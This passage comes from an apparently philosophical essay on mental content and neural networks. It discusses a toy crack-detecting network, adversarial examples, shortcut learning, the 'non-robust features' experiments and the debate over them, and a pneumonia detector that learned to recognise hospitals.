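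This drop is easier to explain with separate factors than with broad contents. If a model's states are about illnesses because of the texts it was trained on, they were about illnesses in both settings, so their content cannot explain the difference. The explanation depends on how the model responds to full and partial descriptions, which descriptions people give it, and how they use its answers. In the road network case, the two copies receive the same inputs from different worlds, whereas here the models received different inputs. So part of the change in the models' outputs is an ordinary change in behavior, which an individualist can easily explain.

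### What counts as success

The calculation for the road networks depends on the mechanism, the road and which column of the table someone chooses. On road A, the network's activation coincides with a crack in 95 percent of flagged cases, with a shadow in 5 percent, and with a thin dark line in all of them. These figures alone don't determine whether the shadows are errors. So Egan's list of functions, algorithms and correlations can explain a system's success only if someone has already specified the task.

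Egan thinks the question the theorist set out to answer determines which correlations matter. The states of a visual system might, by coincidence, also vary with the stock market, but a theory of vision can ignore this because it isn't meant to explain how the brain tracks share prices. The road crew wants to find cracks, and that determines which column to use for the road networks.

This seems less satisfactory for animals. A frog that snaps only at pellets will starve, which is a failure whatever question a theorist is asking. But an individualist can treat the frog's need for food as another separate fact, one that makes snapping at a pellet a failure without determining what the frog's inner state represents. Shea's stabilizing history can play the same role for copy A. The crew's feedback rewarded flags on cracks, which is a good reason to count a flag on a shadow as an error. So the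 explanation specifies what counts as success only if it includes a fact about needs, purposes or training that inspecting the weights won't reveal.

### Different networks that do the same job

Egan argues for narrow kinds on the ground that, other things being equal, a theory's generalizations cover more cases the less its kinds depend on the surroundings. This holds across places, since the description "flags thin dark lines" fits the network on every road, but it is less obvious that it holds across systems.

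Suppose a third network, C, uses a heat camera and flags every crack and no shadows. On road A, the original network flags 100 lines and C flags 95 of them. A road authority that has bought both will say that both are good at finding cracks, and will expect fewer potholes wherever it installs either one. No narrow description fits both networks and excludes those that are useless on road A, because the two take different inputs and compute different functions. They have in common only that most of their flags mark cracks, which is a relation to the road.

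Williamson makes a similar argument against narrow content. Exact duplicates share all their narrow contents, but he thinks internalists have no idea what it takes for two people who are not duplicates to share one. Two people with very different brains can both believe that there are tigers, and it is easy to say what they have in common if we can mention tigers. This objection is weaker against Egan's view, because differently built devices can compute the same mathematical function. But that does not help with C, which computes a different function.

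An individualist can accept the generalization about crack-finders as one about networks and roads together, and she has a reason to include the roads. Someone who classed both networks as crack-finders because of how they did on road A would expect them to do equally well on road B. But on road B the original network flags 100 lines, of which 5 are cracks, while C flags only those 5. The broad category therefore covers more kinds of network than the narrow one, but in fewer places. The road authority needs the broad category to compare products from different makers, but it has to measure each product again on every new road.

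## Adversarial examples and shortcut learning

Testing a crack-detecting network on one road does not fully show how it will perform there. The network may rely on a cue that has nothing to do with cracks, which researchers call shortcut learning. It may also fail on an image that looks just like one it got right. If someone altered the image to fool the network, researchers call it an adversarial example. In both cases people say that the network has made a mistake, although it does the same arithmetic with the same weights as when it is right.

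### Small changes and misleading cues

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network's answer changes but a person's does not. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 percent confidence, after a change too faint for anyone to see. Stickers have led networks to read a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses led face-recognition software to identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 percent of the time. An attacker who can inspect a network can search for the change that most raises the score of a wrong answer. The resulting images often fool other networks, including ones the attacker has never inspected.

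The same trick works on the road network. The network flags the input (0.9, 0.59, 0.9), which has an activation of 0.11. If someone brightens the middle pixel by 0.02, which few people would notice, the activation falls to 0.09 and the network no longer flags the image, though both images may show the same crack. Changes of 0.02 to all three pixels can shift the activation by at most 0.04, so the trick works only in borderline cases. In larger networks, small changes can add up. Changes of 0.02 to each input could shift a unit with 3,072 inputs and weights with an average size of 0.5 by about 31, which helps to explain how an attacker can change the answer for a clear photograph of a panda.

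A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the correct label in the training data but is not what the label refers to. Animals use shortcuts too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colors of its walls, until experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

Models that answer questions about pictures also take shortcuts. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues in which models answered questions about diagrams better than chance even without the diagrams. A model can sometimes get the answer from the wording of the question or, as *TopoPerception* (2025) notes, infer one object from another because the two appear together so often. In both cases, the model's score overstates how well it reads pictures.

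### Training on images with the wrong labels

Many researchers used to think that adversarial examples came from noise that networks had picked up from their particular training data. An experiment from 2019 changed the discussion. The networks in it were small by today's standards, but later work still starts from its results. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proceeded as follows:

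1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They relabeled the altered image with the target class.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and new labels alone.
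5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The alterations were tiny. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and an alteration of the maximum size, spread evenly, would change each number by about 0.009, or roughly two steps on the usual scale of 256 levels. To a person, the new training set looked like normal photographs with wrong labels.

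In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked the target classes at random. In the other, they gave each class the label of the next one, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from what people can see in these pictures would call cats deer and get every test photograph wrong. The researchers also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test photographs that the new networks classified correctly.

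| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, label of the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 11 percent on Restricted ImageNet. The visible contents of the altered images did not match their new labels, so the networks must have learned mainly from the alterations. What they learned also helped them classify unaltered photographs, so the alterations must resemble patterns in ordinary photographs of the target class.

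Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, and define them for the case of two classes. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature be any function f that turns an image x into a number, whether or not an internal unit computes it. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way allowed. Suppose a faint texture gives 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, the shape of the ears gives 1 and −1, and the attacker can shift either value by 0.3. The average for the ears falls from 1 to 0.7, so they remain useful. The average for the texture falls from 0.1 to −0.2, so the texture now indicates the wrong animal.

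A network trained to be as accurate as possible will tend to use the texture as well as the ears, since both improve its accuracy and nothing in ordinary training favors the ears. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because the distinction between the two features comes from what people can see.

### What later tests confirmed and disputed

Several researchers published criticisms the same year, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Gabriel Goh suspected that the alterations added traces of the target class's visible features to the images. This could explain part of the result with random labels, but not the other version, in which the visible features point to a wrong class.

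Eric Wallace suggested that the new network merely learned the old one's associations from its labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that it learned them this way, but don't think this is the whole explanation. Suppose the old network associates green backgrounds with frogs, and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on its labels will also associate green with frogs. That association helps it classify new photographs only because frogs really do tend to appear against green backgrounds. On this account, many adversarial examples work through shortcuts too faint for people to see.

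Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others like it, and a new network could learn nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. (This Crawford is not the philosopher who wrote about Fodor.) Their networks reached 62.0 percent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 percent with the label of the next class. With examples of Nakkiran's type, which they call adversarial bugs, accuracy was 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about as good as guessing.

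When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the images and varied their colors, about 95 percent of the usual adversarial examples kept their wrong class, while about 86 percent of the bugs went back to the right one.

The main finding has therefore held up, but its interpretation is less settled. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of images. Across four training methods on CIFAR-10, images with only robust features gave at least 79 percent of the accuracy that the original images gave, while images with only non-robust features gave as little as 31 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. They extracted both kinds of features from networks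 trained with labels, which could favor that method, but the robust features still carried over to the others.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose instead that networks are vulnerable because of superposition, the crowding of concepts that makes single units hard to label. In toy models, they could control robustness by changing the amount of superposition, and could also control superposition by changing robustness. In a larger image network they report only the second result, so the evidence that superposition makes such networks vulnerable is weaker.

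### A pneumonia detector that could recognize hospitals

Shortcuts can also be visible to anyone who looks for them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured accuracy by the probability that a neural network scores a random X-ray with signs of pneumonia higher than a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A neural network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

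About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH ones. A program that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have reached an AUC of 0.861. Networks could easily have done something similar, since Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital system and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images.

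The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 could have other causes, such as differences between the patients, so the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. When they selected X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both training sites, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training sites. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one training site as at the other, the network did better at the training sites but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue.

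Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a similar failure in networks that detect COVID-19. The networks' accuracy was high on X-rays from sources they had seen in training but poor on X-rays from other sources. The researchers suspect that differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning caused the gap.

### Where the mistake lies

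A network computes a single function, which gives one answer for the panda and another for the altered panda. No unit fails in between. An engineer who has every activation for both images can explain both answers, but she cannot tell from the activations which answer is wrong. For that she must know what the photograph shows. There are at least four ways to understand this, and they lead to different expectations about how to repair the network:

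1. The label "panda" never explained anything about the network.
2. The label does not explain the answer, but one needs it to say that the answer is an error.
3. The network has a narrower content of its own, which concerns pixels, and its answer was correct by that standard.
4. The label was wrong, and another label that also names something in the world fits better.

Someone who agrees with Egan that the theory is purely mathematical can accept that the label never explained anything. On this view, "panda" and "gibbon" are names for two outputs. Training fits this description, since the program that adjusts the weights receives only the number of each class, and a network learned to classify frogs from the relabeled images of dogs.

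On this view, the network has no broken part for engineers to find. To get different answers, they must replace the function it computes, and they should expect to lose whatever the old cues contributed. The results of adversarial training, the usual remedy, support this. A program alters each training image to fool the network, then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, this raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0 to 70.9 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 95.3 to 90.8 percent. A purely mathematical description, however, gives no reason to count 70.9 percent as better than 0.

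Engineers need the label to know which answers to correct. Adversarial training uses it for this, by changing the image and keeping the label. Engineers also need the label to know when they have changed an image too much, because an alteration that turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog ought to change the answer. The standard is a person's judgment, which is less fixed than it seems. Buckner cites one study in which altered images fooled people who saw them only briefly, and another in which people could often guess which label a network would give to a nonsense image.

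A repair that uses labels only to mark errors will miss any shortcut that gives correct answers during training. Even if every X-ray were labeled correctly, the network would still learn to recognize Mount Sinai. *MVI-Bench* (2025) makes the same point about models that answer questions about pictures, where shortcuts are hard to prevent if training supplies answers without reasons. One remedy is to train with more information than the class label. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image networks often attended to the background when classifying birds and to hair color in portraits. Networks trained with guidance from language attended more to the bird or the face, and did better on test sets where the cue was misleading.

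The fact that we need a label to identify errors does not by itself show that the label's content is broad. Engineers on a Twin Earth where "pandas" were a different species that looked the same would correct the same answers, as with the label "Texas".

An individualist might prefer to say that the network was not wrong by its own standards. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes this idea concrete by estimating the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. The dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the images in the set vary. For CIFAR-10 photographs of a given class, it is about 10 to 20, depending on the method. For the set that a standard network accepts, one method gives about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so nearly every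 picture, whatever it shows, is close to one that the network would confidently assign to the class.

If this set is the network's own concept of a cat, then the altered dog belongs to it and there is no error to correct. The prediction about repair is that correcting particular images will leave the set almost as large as before, so engineers will have to shrink the set itself. Salvatore and colleagues studied 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better, but that even the most robust networks accepted vastly more images than people would.

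The measurement is more useful than the claim that the set is a content. Segal could say that P's visual state represents a thin dark mark, because cracks and shadows look alike. But the members of the set for "cat" share nothing that anyone can describe, and some of them look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that matches images to phrases, and found that the set for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Calling such a set a content adds nothing to the statement that the network responds to its members. Egan makes the same complaint about Segal, and it applies more strongly here.

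For the X-rays, it is more natural to say that the label "shows pneumonia" was wrong. "Looks like an X-ray from Mount Sinai" better describes part of what the pneumonia score tracked. If this label is right, the score should follow the hospital when the two labels disagree, and balancing the data should remove the problem, as it did. But the new label applies only under narrow conditions. If Mount Sinai bought machines that produced a different pattern in the image, the network would still respond to the old pattern and not to the hospital, so a description of the pattern would predict more than the hospital's name.

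With adversarial examples, nobody knows what the better label would be. If non-robust features are real properties of cats and frogs, filtering them out of the training images should make the trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding the images from the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 21.9 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 0 percent for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9 percent for adversarial training.

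### Lens flares and other artifacts

Buckner thinks researchers have been too quick to divide such cues into signal and noise. He adds a third category, the artifact, which is useful for prediction but comes partly from the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light source is, although the scene contained no disc of light where the flare appears. His own example is a forest in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a migraine aura as he cycled past. The aura was a reliable sign of that forest on a sunny day but not a feature of it.

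A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a finite number of smooth waves are added up to approximate a sudden step, the sum overshoots at the edge of the step. The overshoot shows exactly where the step is but distorts its height, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the edge without removing it. Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may similarly arise from the interaction between the statistics of images and the way networks process them. He leaves open that others are real features that people cannot perceive, like the plumage colors that birds can see with an extra type of color receptor.

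If a cue is an artifact, engineers should look for the design choice that produces it rather than start with better labels or more photographs. For example, networks that generate images used to produce pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern. Researchers traced the pattern to one step in how the networks enlarge an image, and changing that step reduced it.

Buckner proposes two tests for telling artifacts from real features. The first is to see whether a feature appears with many different methods. Li and colleagues in effect ran this test, and their result counts against non-robust features, but the success of the relabeled images across different network designs counts in favor of those features. The second test is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. For example, taking a drug for the migraine changes nothing in the forest, and editing a particular scanner's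 marks out of an X-ray changes nothing in the patient's lungs.

Artifacts can also come from the tools researchers use to examine a network. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that a small edit to a text usually changes its meaning only slightly, so a feature labeled "sadness", for example, should survive the edit. In most of the situations it tested, tiny edits could change which features the autoencoder reported while hardly affecting the language model's own activations. The label then fails even though the model is doing nothing unusual, so the autoencoder needs repair.

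The work on adversarial bugs suggests that no single reading fits every case. Crawford and colleagues tried a form of training that favors weights whose performance does not drop when they shift slightly. Among successful attacks of the weakest kind, this cut the share of bugs from 64 to 28 percent by one of their criteria. The smallest input change that could exploit useful features stayed at 0.38 on average, but adversarial training raised it to 1.61. The first method therefore works on blind spots peculiar to a particular set of weights, while adversarial training works on cues that the data contain.

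Whether a cue should be removed can depend on what the user wants. Buckner points out that the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, so in that film they are not artifacts. Likewise, an archivist who wants to sort unmarked X-rays by hospital could use the cue that spoiled the pneumonia detector.
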